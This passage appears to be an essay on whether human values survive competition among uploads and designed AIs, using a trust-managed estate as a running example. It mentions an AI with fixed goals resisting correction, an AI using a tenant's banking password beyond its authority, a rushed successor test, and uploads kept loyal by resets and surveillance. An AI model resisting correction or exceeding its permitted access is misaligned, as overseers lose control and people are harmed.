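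Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed whether uploads would enjoy their work. *Superintelligence 18*, an online guide to part of the book, summarises the considerations. Employers would probably choose people who like working, happiness might help people work harder, and uploads would be spared injury and some other present causes of misery. However, the traits that helped humans survive might not help uploads.

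### Whether play and art would survive as signals

There is an evolutionary argument that uploads would keep art and play. People put great effort into things with no narrow practical use, such as dancing, joking and writing poetry, and they did so while evolution was shaping them. Biologists explain some apparently wasteful behaviour and anatomy as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so a peahen can judge his health by it. Likewise, a witty poem is evidence of a quick mind. If uploads also needed to prove their qualities to one another, competition might favour those who kept making art and playing.

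Bostrom doubts that this would protect what we value. Many of these displays exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads could also prove their qualities in simpler ways. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's expensive suit, and an auditor who could inspect an upload's mind might certify its intelligence without needing poetry as evidence. Even if extravagant displays survived, they might not be worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs showed their standing by publicly destroying huge quantities of their own wealth.

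The point about auditors seems strongest for uploads with many copies. Alexander imagines an upload who, before asking another out, checks how often her copies have said yes to his. The figure is 87.35 per cent. An employer could likewise read the work records of ten thousand copies of Ruth and learn far more from them than from any display.

But the signalling argument concerns only one reason art might survive. A lineage might also keep music because it helps tired workers rest, or because the owners of capital like listening to it.

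### People who own but do not copy

Bostrom describes two ways that his "eudaemonic agents", the ones that remain conscious and still enjoy things for their own sake, might be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

Hanson expected the share of people who refused to make many copies of themselves to shrink. He told them to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". They would be rich because the economy would grow enormously and uploads could spend much of their earnings repaying loans from people who owned capital. A human whose wages had collapsed could then stop working and still grow richer every year.

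How marginal such people became would depend on how much they spent. Say a retired teacher who never uploads owns a millionth of the world's capital and lends it to firms that run uploads. Her loans earn enough for her wealth to grow as fast as the economy before she spends anything. If she spends 2 per cent of her wealth each time the economy doubles, she has about 23 per cent of her original share left after 73 doublings. If she spends 0.1 per cent, she has 93 per cent left. She would soon struggle to spend even that much, because her wealth would grow far faster than her wants. Her share of the population would fall almost to zero, but she could still pay ten thousand copies of Ruth to sit with people who would otherwise die alone.

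The most common values among workers might therefore not be the ones that directed the economy. If owners could hire the same uploads and earn the same return whatever their values, selection would have little effect on owners' values. This condition, in which competitive success no longer depends on an agent's values, is called decoupling. Hanson evidently did not expect decoupling to be complete, since he thought that those who held back from copying would have a falling share of both wealth and population. If lineages that copy earn even slightly more on their money than the teacher earns on her loans, the difference will compound.

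Bostrom gives further reasons why private wealth might not be enough. Powerful competitors might rob the owners or get governments to pass laws against them. The owners' values might also drift, or their heirs might not share them. Even if people all agreed on what they value, they might spend too little on preserving it. A million people could each want music-loving minds to exist in the distant future, but each could reason that her own contribution would make no difference and spend the money on something else.

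Hanson is less worried that uploads would rob ordinary people. He observed that short people don't band together to kill tall people, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next, and partly because some of their close friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups who live apart. He therefore wanted uploads to live and trade among ordinary people, and thought it would be especially unwise to treat them as property or tax them heavily. However, his comparison assumes that both sides need the same laws to protect them. A retired teacher might be useful to uploads only because respecting the teacher's property sets an example, and modified minds of the kind Alexander describes might not care about that example.

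### Whether laws could limit copying

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and the two argued about it by email in 2006. A journal published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes complained that Hanson had treated low wages and selection as inevitable. He argued that governments could limit how often uploads copied themselves, set minimum wages, cap the working week at 50 hours and ban drugs that made workers loyal. They could also require employers to leave uploads at least 30 per cent of their processing time for themselves. In his blog post *Disagreement Case Study*, Hanson explained that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first, as a baseline, and that he had not been recommending it.

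Hughes was right that laws could change which values spread. If the contract lawyers' market had a minimum wage of £60,000, there would be 200 posts, and Olga, Dev and Ruth would all be willing to have copies fill them. Ruth could no longer win posts by accepting lower pay. She might still win them by working through the night, but a fifty-hour cap would prevent that too. Selection would continue, but it would favour whoever did the best work within those hours.

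In the debate, Hanson objected that high minimum wages would prevent most uploads from existing, and that people would break the law. Suppose the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers, who would legally cost him $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, they will cost $10,000 a year, plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies won't report him, because they are all John Smith. To catch him, inspectors would need to search every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or work out how many workers each product ought to need. Hanson found it hard to imagine a law raising wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level. He added that to stop selection, governments would also have to severely limit the number of copies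 of each individual.

The tenfold ceiling is a guess, and the example depends on cheap hardware. If each copy needed 10,000 processors, as the first uploads might, John would have to hide 100 million processors. Limits on copying would therefore be easiest to enforce early, when there were few uploads, and harder as hardware improved. Hughes hoped that monitoring would become cheaper too. He compared copying laws to speed limits. Drivers on Connecticut's highways ignored the limits because nobody could afford enough police, but a tracker in every car could enforce them cheaply. The public would then have to decide how much surveillance to accept.

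Bostrom prefers taxes to bans. A tax on outsourcing, with the proceeds going to minds that still enjoy their lives, would let firms outsource where it was most useful while keeping those minds economically viable. Any country that adopted the tax alone would be at a disadvantage, and all three men concluded that effective limits would need some form of worldwide coordination.

One reader of *Superintelligence 18* proposed a rule that would interfere less. Each lineage would receive a basic income and could make as many copies as it could support. Olga's lineage could then remain small and comfortable whatever Ruth's did. Another reader replied that most individuals would still belong to lineages that had chosen to have many copies living in poverty, and that lineages like Olga's would have to defend their property against rivals who spent less on pleasure and more on competing.

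### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson does not think that a world full of Ruths would be bad. In the debate with Hughes, he said that it is good to create people whose lives are worth living. A high minimum wage would prevent a vast number of uploads from existing, and he considered this an argument against it, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes replied that only people who already exist have rights. He also asked whether Hanson accepted what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. Hanson answered that this had never seemed repugnant to him.

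He also expects that uploads on subsistence wages would work most of the time but, unlike poor humans, need never be hungry, cold or ill, and could have luxurious virtual surroundings. In *The Age of Em*, he asks readers who dislike this future to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents. Elsewhere he compares such readers to parents thinking of disowning a child. The parents may be right to do it, but they should first find out how the child lives and whether the values it has rejected were that important to them.

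Alexander accepts that uploads whom employers chose for their love of work might be perfectly happy working eighteen hours a day, but he points out that most of the people in *Brave New World* are happy too. He admits that his values are provincial and arbitrary, and that our ancestors would have been just as horrified by us, but he sees no reason to stop defending his values.

The two men are partly answering different questions. Hanson asks whether the uploads would be glad to exist, and in his model most of them would be, because their originals agreed to be copied only on that condition. But their gladness could not reassure Olga, who wanted there to be music in the world. It also wouldn't reassure anyone about the uploads themselves if employers controlled their sense of reward. Ruth loved drafting contracts before she had an employer, so there is good reason to believe her copies when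 they say they are happy in their work. An upload whose employer can switch its pleasure on and off would say the same, no matter how it had felt about the work before.

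## The kinds of machine agent that could serve an owner's goals

An owner who stays rich while uploads compete still needs someone to carry out her wishes. The retired teacher can pay ten thousand copies of Ruth to sit with the dying, but she can't supervise them all, and the copies would rather draft contracts. She could also choose other kinds of agent, which differ mainly in where their goals come from. This matters most when the job outlasts the owner.

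Suppose Harriet, who is seventy, owns some farmland, an old oak wood and thirty cottages let to local families. She wants the wood to stand, the families to stay at rents they can afford, and the estate to be solvent in a hundred years. She puts everything into a trust. The trustees will appoint a manager and choose their own successors.

| Manager | How Harriet's goals reach it | What it wants for itself |
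|---|---|---|
| A copy of Harriet | Copied with the rest of her mind | Whatever she wanted for herself |
| Another person's upload, hired for wages | A contract and its own good faith | Pay, free time, a good name |
| An upload held as property | Orders and threats | To avoid pain and get free |
| An upload chosen or altered for loyalty | Its devotion to her | Her approval |
| A designed AI trained to follow instructions | Each instruction | Nothing, if the training worked |
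| A designed AI with her goals as its own | Training or programming, before it starts | Only what helps it look after the estate, if the training worked |
| A tool with no lasting goals | Each request | Nothing |

### Managers copied from people

A copy of Harriet would know things that she could not have listed in a will. It would remember that she let the Pryce family off their rent the winter their son was ill, and would recognise a similar case sixty years later. But it would also think of the house as home, and might spend the repair fund on the east wing because Harriet had always wanted to. If she were still alive, the two could argue over who lived there, as the two Martas did over Tom. By the eightieth year, the copy would have managed the estate for longer than Harriet had lived when it was made. If it then raised the rents, the trustees would struggle to tell whether she would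 have approved.

Owen, an upload of an experienced land agent, would do the job for money. Suppose he could secretly sell £200,000 worth of oak, with a one in ten chance that the trustees found out and dismissed him. If the job pays £2,000 a year more than his next best post and he expects to keep it for twenty years, dismissal would cost him £40,000. His expected loss is therefore £4,000, so the threat of dismissal won't protect the wood, and only his conscience or the criminal law will. Low wages make the problem worse, because a worker who earns barely more than he could elsewhere has little to lose.

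Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders might refuse a loan to any upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. He also thought a large family of standardised workers would build a reputation more easily. Suppose 5,000 copies of Owen have similar jobs and would all lose them if one copy stole. The theft then puts £200 million at risk, and the expected loss to the family is £20 million. A copy who cares only about himself may still steal, because his own expected loss is still £4,000, but the other 4,999 have good reason to watch him.

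The trustees might prefer to own Owen's upload. In *The Future of Slavery*, a review of the economic literature posted in 2016, Hanson treats control of a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls someone a slave when another person owns all three. A hired Owen sells some control over his actions and keeps the rest, but an enslaved Owen's only stake in the estate is avoiding punishment. He will probably keep the accounts tidy, because the trustees read them, but let the drains silt up where nobody checks them.

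The trustees could instead look for a manager who wants to serve. One of Caplan's readers suggested copying people who enjoy servitude, since such people surely exist. Harriet's gamekeeper, who has worked for her family for forty years and is proud of it, might be one. His upload would need little supervision while she was alive. After her death, though, it might transfer its devotion to a nephew who laughs like her but wants to sell the wood. If engineers ever learn how to make Owen loyal, the trustees could also pay them to do it, but anyone with the same tools could then redirect his loyalty.

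### Managers that people design

In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants. An intent-aligned manager would have no wishes of its own about the east wing. It could still misunderstand an instruction, because the definition covers only what it tries to do. It would also serve whoever was entitled to instruct it. In year forty, the trustees may be two bankers who never met Harriet and want to sell the wood for timber. The AI would faithfully arrange the sale, and Harriet's wood would be cut down.

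To prevent this, Harriet could have the AI's makers give it her goals as its own. It would then refuse to sell the wood, whoever the trustees were. But the makers would have to get the goals right before she died. Suppose they train it to protect every oak more than a hundred years old. In year sixty a fungus arrives, and the only way to save the wood is to fell two hundred infected old oaks. Harriet would have felled them, though with great sadness, but the AI protects them and the whole wood dies. The AI would also resist having its goal corrected, for the reason Omohundro gave about the chess robot. A manager willing to fell old oaks would be worse by the standard of the AI's present goal.

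A tool avoids both failures because it has no goal that lasts beyond a single request. It might appraise timber or draft a lease when somebody asks. It will never plot against the trustees, but it won't detect the fungus unless one of them asks about the trees. Human trustees must make all the decisions over perhaps four generations, and the estate will keep following Harriet's wishes only if the trustees do.

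### Caplan and Hanson on whether uploads would be slaves

In 2016, Hanson and Bryan Caplan argued over whether employers would hire uploads like Owen or own them. Caplan expected most uploads to be slaves with little personality. He argued that, law and morality aside, an employer's only self-interested reason not to enslave his workers is that he doesn't know what they are capable of. An overseer who demands too little wastes the slave's ability, and one who demands too much punishes someone who is already doing his best. An employer who pays by results can let the worker decide how hard to try.

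Caplan thought copying would solve the employer's problem. The trustees could make a few dozen copies of Owen, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and see what they achieved. They could then demand the same of every other copy and threaten it with horrible pain if it fell short. He didn't expect a rebellion, because people would have chosen docile originals, just as farmers breed docile animals. He also didn't expect owners to become kinder, since kindness would cost more as the number of uploads grew. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, so he called this a great outcome, in which humans would be rich and safe and nobody would suffer. The threats could work even if uploads aren't conscious, because an accurate upload would act to avoid pain whether or not it felt any.

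In an Econlib (2016) exchange, Caplan pointed out that Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany had used pain freely on slave labourers, because the penalty for quitting was death. Hanson answered that those labourers were not known for high productivity, and neither are slaves today. He added that most people in history have not been slaves, even when competition was strong. He saw no good reason to expect most uploads to be slaves, though he did not claim that all of them would be free. After reviewing the slavery literature, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a rationale for Caplan's view.

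The blogger Bradley Hansen did not know what an em was, but he objected to the review's history. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) called the review "a bit too quick" and said that some of its statements were wrong and that people could reasonably contest others. Even a flawless history of slavery would be a limited guide to ems, though, because no slave-owner could test copies of a worker to find out what he was capable of.

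Peter McCluskey, another of Caplan's readers, challenged the claim about information. Test results tell an employer what to demand only if the work stays much the same, and a fast upload's work would have to stay the same for a very long time. If a human owner checks once a day, an ordinary upload worker might go three or four subjective years between checks. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, which were not typical of the conditions in which slavery worked well. The fastest managers might do thousands of years of work between checks. He thought that a firm under close human control would be too static to compete with firms that gave their upload managers more freedom, or with firms started by uploads for themselves.

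McCluskey's objection is strong for software firms but weaker for an estate. Oaks grow at the same pace however fast their manager thinks, so the trustees could run Owen at human speed and inspect his work every evening. Caplan's scheme would have a different problem on an estate. Thirty copies of Owen could show within a week how quickly he can audit the accounts, but not how good a wood he can grow in sixty years, so the trustees would not know what standard to hold him to.

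The two economists also disagreed about how much docility mattered. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that if people copied the most "robot-like" humans and treated them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details in *The Age of Em* would be wrong. Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of the book. Caplan later put the figure at 80 per cent. Hanson counted 63 per cent from Caplan's own list and traced half of those errors to the idea that uploads would be literally like robots, never disagreeing with one another and upset only by disappointing their masters.

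In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to state Caplan's position in terms Caplan would accept. In his version, people would feel no more sympathy for uploads than for other mammals, and might enjoy dominating them enough to make them docile even if that reduced their output. Caplan said this was mostly right, but that owners would want docile slaves because they were more profitable. In the Econlib (2016) discussion that followed, a reader doubted that slaves would be more profitable than free workers in many modern jobs.

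Caplan is probably right that employers would choose compliant uploads for work they could easily measure, but managing Harriet's estate is not that kind of work. When the bankers want to sell the wood, the trust needs a manager who will tell them that Harriet forbade it, whereas a docile slave would look for a buyer.

### Hanson's case for ordinary law

In 1994 Hanson argued for letting uploads live and trade among ordinary people. His argument also counts against owning them, since, as he noted, slaves have rebelled. He compared the fear that uploads would seize power and refuse to repay their loans to a fear that our children would take over and refuse to repay their student loans or pay for Social Security. Our children could presumably do this one day, but we don't worry much about it. They have friends, savings and careers that depend on the same laws as ours.

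Uploads could have the same ties if they lent and sold through ordinary institutions, as Hanson wanted. If Owen keeps his savings in an ordinary bank and can sue for unpaid wages, he relies on the same courts that protect the trust's title to the wood, so he would lose by helping to destroy them. If the trustees owned him, he would have no such reason to support the courts, which would return him to the estate whenever he escaped.

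In a footnote, Hanson extended the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt". It seems weaker for them, at least for designed AIs that want little for themselves. Wages or a pension would not win over a manager that cared only about old oaks. Such a manager would have reason to respect the courts while they protected the trees, but perhaps not after a judge allowed the trustees to sell.

An upload's legal rights would also be hard to enforce, because thieves could copy it. Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could secretly duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates to make them work. He expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about this, and to prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. A free Owen would probably insist on controlling his own file. The trustees would then have no backup if he resigned or had an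 accident, so they might have to pay extra for a manager they could not copy.

### Uploads compared with designed AI

The best reason to give the estate to an upload is that nobody has to write Harriet's goals down. Her copy would know what to do about the fungus, although she had never thought about fungus. Even Owen, who doesn't share her goals, would understand what she meant by "look after the wood". People also have long experience of employing one another. They know that managers pad their expenses and favour their friends, and they have auditors and courts to limit the damage.

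But uploads would also have human faults. A manager who wants a home, a reputation and company has many reasons to neglect the oaks, and his values could change over a century. Engineers might not be able to remove these faults without damaging something else, because they could port a mind without understanding how it works.

A designed AI could in principle want much less. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the makers of a digital mind could give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. They are discussing how easily such a mind's life could go well, but the idea also applies to AIs that serve an owner. A manager with only this preference would not want the owner's property for itself.

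It would also have no reason to manage the estate, because the stars would exist either way. For it to do any work, its makers would have to give it a preference about the estate, and they would again have to decide what to specify about old trees and fungus. Besides making an AI unselfish, its makers therefore need to give it the right goal and be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

Even an AI given the right goal might overstep its authority. For example, an AI told to collect overdue rents could come across a tenant's banking password and use it to take the money.

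A failure like this would not be enough to show what the AI was trying to do. It might have misjudged what the trustees had allowed, or it might have learned in training to finish tasks even when that meant exceeding its limits. If its makers found the fault in testing, they could try to retrain it, which would probably be easier than getting Owen to break an equally bad habit.

However, the comparison with uploads is lopsided, because researchers can observe designed AIs misbehaving but nobody has yet tested an upload. Some human employees would use the password too. A designed AI's misbehavior is a reason to doubt that it would serve dependably, but it doesn't show that an upload would be better.

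Over a century, the manager would also need replacing. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting obsolete digital minds often, because a copy of the newest edition can take over at once. They add that if such minds matter morally, those whose lives are cut short could have a strong claim to compensation or to more time. Harriet might therefore owe something to each discarded manager.

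Each replacement also risks losing her goals. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* points out that even a small risk of failure can become a large one over many rounds of copying and redesign. Suppose the trust installs a new AI every year, and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals. The chance that Harriet's goals survive a hundred replacements is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the trust would need to cut the risk at each replacement to about one in 10,000. These figures assume that nobody notices and repairs a failure. The trustees would probably notice if the new manager sold the wood, but they might not notice if it was slightly less patient with tenants than the last one.

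Harriet could avoid these handovers by keeping the same upload for the whole century, but she would then depend on how one mind aged. A mixed arrangement looks better than either. A designed AI could run the estate, a copy of Harriet could advise it on what she would have wanted, and the trustees could control the money. The copy's knowledge of her wishes would still be useful, and its longing for the east wing would do less harm. If designed AI comes first, as seems likely, the trust would have to start without the copy, and the AI's makers would have to rely on what Harriet could tell them.

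### When every owner can hire equally good agents

Suppose these problems were solved, and anyone could hire a manager who was both faithful and highly capable. Harriet's neighbour Gerald wants to fell his trees, build warehouses and leave his fortune to a yacht club. He and the trust hire equally good managers at the same price. The basic case for decoupling is that neither gains an advantage from having a better manager, so neither set of values should drive out the other.

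Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a version of the argument that he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose AIs with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs on average. Together, humans should therefore keep an average of 99 per cent of the influence.

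Delegating to an agent can work even for owners whose tastes would hold them back in competition. An owner who loves leisure could hire an industrious manager, reinvest everything for a century and take her leisure afterwards. If the manager did whatever a more ruthless competitor would do and then handed over the proceeds, the owner would lose nothing by having gentler values.

Harriet can't wait, however, because the trust can't fell a three-hundred-year-old oak now and buy it back in a hundred years. She also has to keep the rents low while the tenants are alive. Suppose she and Gerald start with equal fortunes, and his grows by 3 per cent a year while hers grows by 2.5 per cent because she spends the rest on her tenants and trees. She will have about 61 per cent as much as he has after a century ((1.025/1.03)¹⁰⁰), and about 9 per cent after five centuries. Competition would still favour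 Gerald, even though both managers were equally good.

Checking new managers could have the same effect. If Gerald doesn't mind what his successors value as long as they are powerful, he can install each new AI on the day it comes out, while Harriet's trust has to test it first. In a story in *Alignment Might Never Be Solved*, an AI that wants to make paperclips has a two-day test to check that its improved successor will want paperclips too. When it discovers 1,193 copies of a rival AI building successors with little concern for what those will want, it has to release its own successor within two hours to keep its lead, so it cuts the test short. If such races continue, the values that spread will be those of agents that don't much care what their successors value.

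Some readers of the essay thought this problem would fade. One suggested that if complicated, messy AIs are too hard to check, an AI could choose not to build them. Another expected designs with fewer internal connections to be faster and easier to verify. The essay's writer replied that an agent that limited itself to such designs might keep losing a noticeable share of its resources to that restriction for a very long time.

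How far Harriet falls behind Gerald depends on the size of this tax. If checking slows the trust's growth by half a percentage point a year, she falls as far behind as she did over the rents. If it slows growth by a hundredth of a point, she still has about 99 per cent of Gerald's wealth after a century. Very capable agents might make checking cheap, with most of the expense coming only once, when they worked out how to do it. But the minds they had to check would be getting more capable too, so the cost might not keep falling.

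Equally good agents may also not be available to everyone. Gerald's goal is profit, which is easy to measure, so an AI's makers can train it by rewarding profit. Harriet wants thirty families to feel secure in their homes, which is much harder to measure. Her manager might therefore be less capable than Gerald's, or pursue a crude substitute for what she wanted, such as the number of tenants who didn't complain.

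Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks whether good values would still have inherent disadvantages in competition if these technical problems were solved and AI had replaced human labour. He discusses the threat of "locust-like" values, whose holders devour resources in order to spread. Harriet can't copy that strategy, because devouring the wood would defeat her purpose. One of Carlsmith's readers thought it about 80 per cent likely that in space it would be easier to defend resources than to seize them, in which case careful owners could mostly hold on to what they had. On that basis, the reader estimated that about 20 per cent of the future's value would be lost to such competition. These are one person's guesses, but it seems right that decoupling is more plausible if owners can defend what they have without growing as fast as their rivals.

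Continued competition need not be a disaster. It could wear away bad values as well as good ones, so an AI with a worthless fixed goal might also struggle to keep it forever. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values themselves came from competition for scarce resources, the same process that produced the complexity of life. He also points out that when one party seems likely to take over, the others band together against it. Machine agents might develop something like loyalty or fairness for similar reasons. But there is no obvious reason they would grow fond of old oaks, and their fairness to one another would not save the wood if Harriet's trust could not afford to protect it.

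## Whether values could be held fixed by saving, testing and resetting minds

Harriet's trustees can't be sure what a manager will want after eighty years in the job, but they could arrange for no manager to serve that long. Suppose they test Owen's upload thoroughly, save it, and start a new copy from that saved state every day. Each copy works until the evening, writes up its notes and ends. Even in the trust's hundredth year, the copy collecting the rents will have been a manager for less than a day, so its values will have had almost no time to change.

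Shulman examined what this method could do in his 2010 paper on superorganisms. These are groups of related uploads whose members accept deletion for the group's sake. He began with the method's effect on output, because that effect might make the method common.

### Why employers would reset their workers

People work much better at some hours than at others, and they do no work while asleep. An employer could save an upload regularly, find the state in which it was most productive, and start a copy of that state whenever a short job came in. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and run another copy on the same hardware.

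Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour or so. For example, if Owen works eight hours a day at an average of 60 per cent of his best pace, a day of computing yields the equivalent of 4.8 of his best hours. If the same hardware ran only fresh copies of Owen at his best, it would yield 24, five times as many. If each copy had to spend a quarter of its time reading about the job, the gain would fall to 3.75 times. For longer jobs, one copy could learn what it needed to know, and the employer could then save that copy and make workers from it.

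A lineage could also use copies to improve itself. Engineers might teach a thousand copies of Owen by a thousand methods, keep the one that learned best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. They could also test simulated drugs and surgery this way. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some discoveries would work only on the lineage that made them, so a lineage that started early would tend to stay ahead.

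All of this requires uploads that accept deletion. A copy like Marta's, which begs for more time at ten to one, would be a poor worker at best and might try to escape. Members of a superorganism would let the employer replace them.

Repeatedly resetting uploaded workers to a saved state would hold their values fixed. Before using that state, engineers could run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, such as an offer of a bribe, and monitor the software while the copies made decisions. Once they trusted the state, they would start every worker from it and stop each one before the tested loyalties could change.

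### How the practice could spread

In the market for contract law, Ruth's copies drove out their rivals because they would each work for £9,000 a year, of which £5,000 went on hardware and loan repayments. Another lineage of equally good lawyers might accept deletion, and one of its machines might do the work of three Ruths. Ruth's copies would charge £27,000 for that work. The new lineage could charge £7,500 and still make a profit, but three Ruths sharing that fee would get £2,500 each and couldn't cover their costs. Shulman expected some kind of superorganism to make up most of the upload population if nobody regulated the market.

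Shared aims could also stop copies from undercutting one another. Ruth's family could have kept its wage up by limiting its numbers, but any member could have ruined the arrangement by secretly making more copies. Members of a superorganism would not want to do this, so a superorganism that had paid to improve its minds could profit from the improvement without patents or copyright, and spend the profits on further experiments.

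A ban on superorganisms might be hard to keep. Shulman, following Hanson, supposed that an economy of uploads could double every few weeks. If so, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon be far richer and better armed than countries that banned them, which would then have to lift their bans or accept its influence.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would be appalled by a nine in ten chance of dying. A superorganism could treat the loss as it treats its daily deletions, because it could use the spoils to build new hardware and fill it with copies. This assumes that its saved states survive the retaliation and that a war would serve its shared aims.

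### Loyal copies in a government

An army, a civil service and a police force could consist of copies of one saved and tested mind. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work, so none would ever come to disagree with the state's founders. There might be as many of these copies as other residents, allowing extremely detailed supervision.

At first, using uploads to watch everyone would be far too expensive. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost of a similar scheme using designed AIs. Eight A100 processors, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, then cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching one person all year would cost nearly $88,000. Using an early upload that needed 10,000 processors would cost over a thousand times as much. If computing became cheap enough, though, a government could afford to watch everyone.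 Finnveden and colleagues also think that a dominant government could manage with much less surveillance, since it would mainly need to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control.

Shulman thought that two governments of this kind could trust each other more than ordinary governments do. Suppose one country uses copies of Nadia, the other uses copies of Viktor, and they agree not to develop a certain weapon. Each lets a joint team of Nadias and Viktors inspect its laboratories. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering, and both sides can read the program's code. Every member sees the same evidence and can raise the alarm independently. The team's messages to the outside are public and too short to hide a code. After the inspection, both countries return the team to its saved state, which erases the inspectors'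 memories of what they saw, whereas ordinary inspectors can only promise to keep it secret.

Shulman mentions that these methods could be used to enforce a liberal democratic constitution and prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction, or to maintain an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. Superorganisms could extend joint inspections to many countries and so form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton would raise the risk that one set of bad values governs everybody, but it would lower the risk of unlimited competition. Under such competition, each lineage has to accept any change to its minds that raises output, even one that might drive them mad or alter their values, because lineages that refuse can no longer afford to exist.

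He thought uploads would probably try to coordinate, if they could, to escape such competition. But by the time they succeeded, selection might already have given them values that earlier people would find worthless. He therefore recommended choosing, testing and raising the first uploads with great care.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that shared values would be harder to maintain and less useful than Shulman supposed. He suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that engineers could easily store and install in every part of a large system. Hanson saw no reason to assume that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. This is a good objection to the general claim that evolution favours ever larger groups with the same values, but resetting doesn't require values to be separable, because engineers who restart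 Owen from a saved state preserve his whole mind, including his values.

Each reset loses what the last copy learned, and here Hanson's criticism is stronger. Suppose one copy of Owen spends a year on drains and another spends it on leases. Each becomes better at its work than the Owen they came from, but nobody knows how to merge them into one mind with both skills. The trust can keep the two specialists and accept a year's change in their values, or it can go back to the saved Owen and lose the skills. Shulman's newer saved states would help, but engineers would have to test each one again. After a while the trust would have many managers with different histories, which is what it had been trying to avoid.

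How much learning is lost by resetting a mind depends on the job. A guard who checks passes at a gate has little left to learn after a thousand days, while a scientist keeps building on earlier work. Superorganisms therefore seem less likely to take over research than routine work, though routine work includes many of the jobs in a police state.

Hanson also argued that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them still more loyal would probably worsen something else, such as mental agility. This argument seems weaker, because evolution could have limited human loyalty for a different reason: people who died for unrelated companions left fewer descendants. That limit wouldn't apply to a copy that ends for the sake of its lineage, since it leaves thousands of minds like its own. Nobody knows whether making an upload more loyal would reduce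 its mental agility.

Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't grow enough food, and nobody needed to make them love the common good. Uploads would have a further advantage, because they could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. The copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Selection would favour uploads who accepted such terms peacefully, but that is a much smaller change than devotion to a superorganism. Superorganisms would also need property rights to protect them from other lineages, and once courts existed, applying the same law among copies of one person would cost little.

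This is persuasive for most business. Marta might well sign such a contract at noon, and a court could enforce it at one o'clock even if her copy had changed its mind. Contracts work less well where there is no court, as between two armed countries, or where nobody trusts the officials who enforce them. Shulman's joint inspectors are meant for those cases, which Hanson's reply does not address.

Hanson's remaining objection is that larger systems share values less closely. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm's staff share more than a nation's citizens. As systems grow, their parts adapt to local conditions and their values diverge, and detecting and correcting this can take a lot of resources. Even identical values don't guarantee good coordination, since two people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. Hanson granted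 that it would often be efficient to train one upload intensively and use its copies for a whole range of jobs, and that the copies would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. He expected this to make groups with shared values a bit larger than they are now, but not worldwide.

The history he relies on concerns minds that nobody could copy. A king who wanted a loyal army had to persuade each new recruit. Copying would remove that difficulty, but copies in the north and south could still learn different things. One of Hanson's readers added that the content of the values matters more than whether everyone shares them. A group won't stay together just because every member agrees that the individual comes first, but it can survive disagreement about nearly everything else if most members put its needs before their own lives.

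### An institution that has already won

In 2022, Shulman returned to the subject with Finnveden and Riedel, asking what an institution could do if it already had uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could tolerate inefficient methods, so Hanson's points about lost innovation and cost would matter much less. The three were writing mainly about designed AI, but most of their methods would also work with uploads.

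Such an institution would store its values in whole minds, because writing preserves too little. We can read what the people who wrote the Bible believed, but we can't ask them about organ transplants. An institution with a saved upload of its founder could run it and ask it about new issues like this one.

The saved file could last almost indefinitely. Engineers would keep copies in many places, compare them and repair any that differed from the rest, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Calculations can be protected similarly, by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. To keep the overall risk of error the same, the number of machines per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a billion steps needs about three times as many machines per step as one of a thousand.

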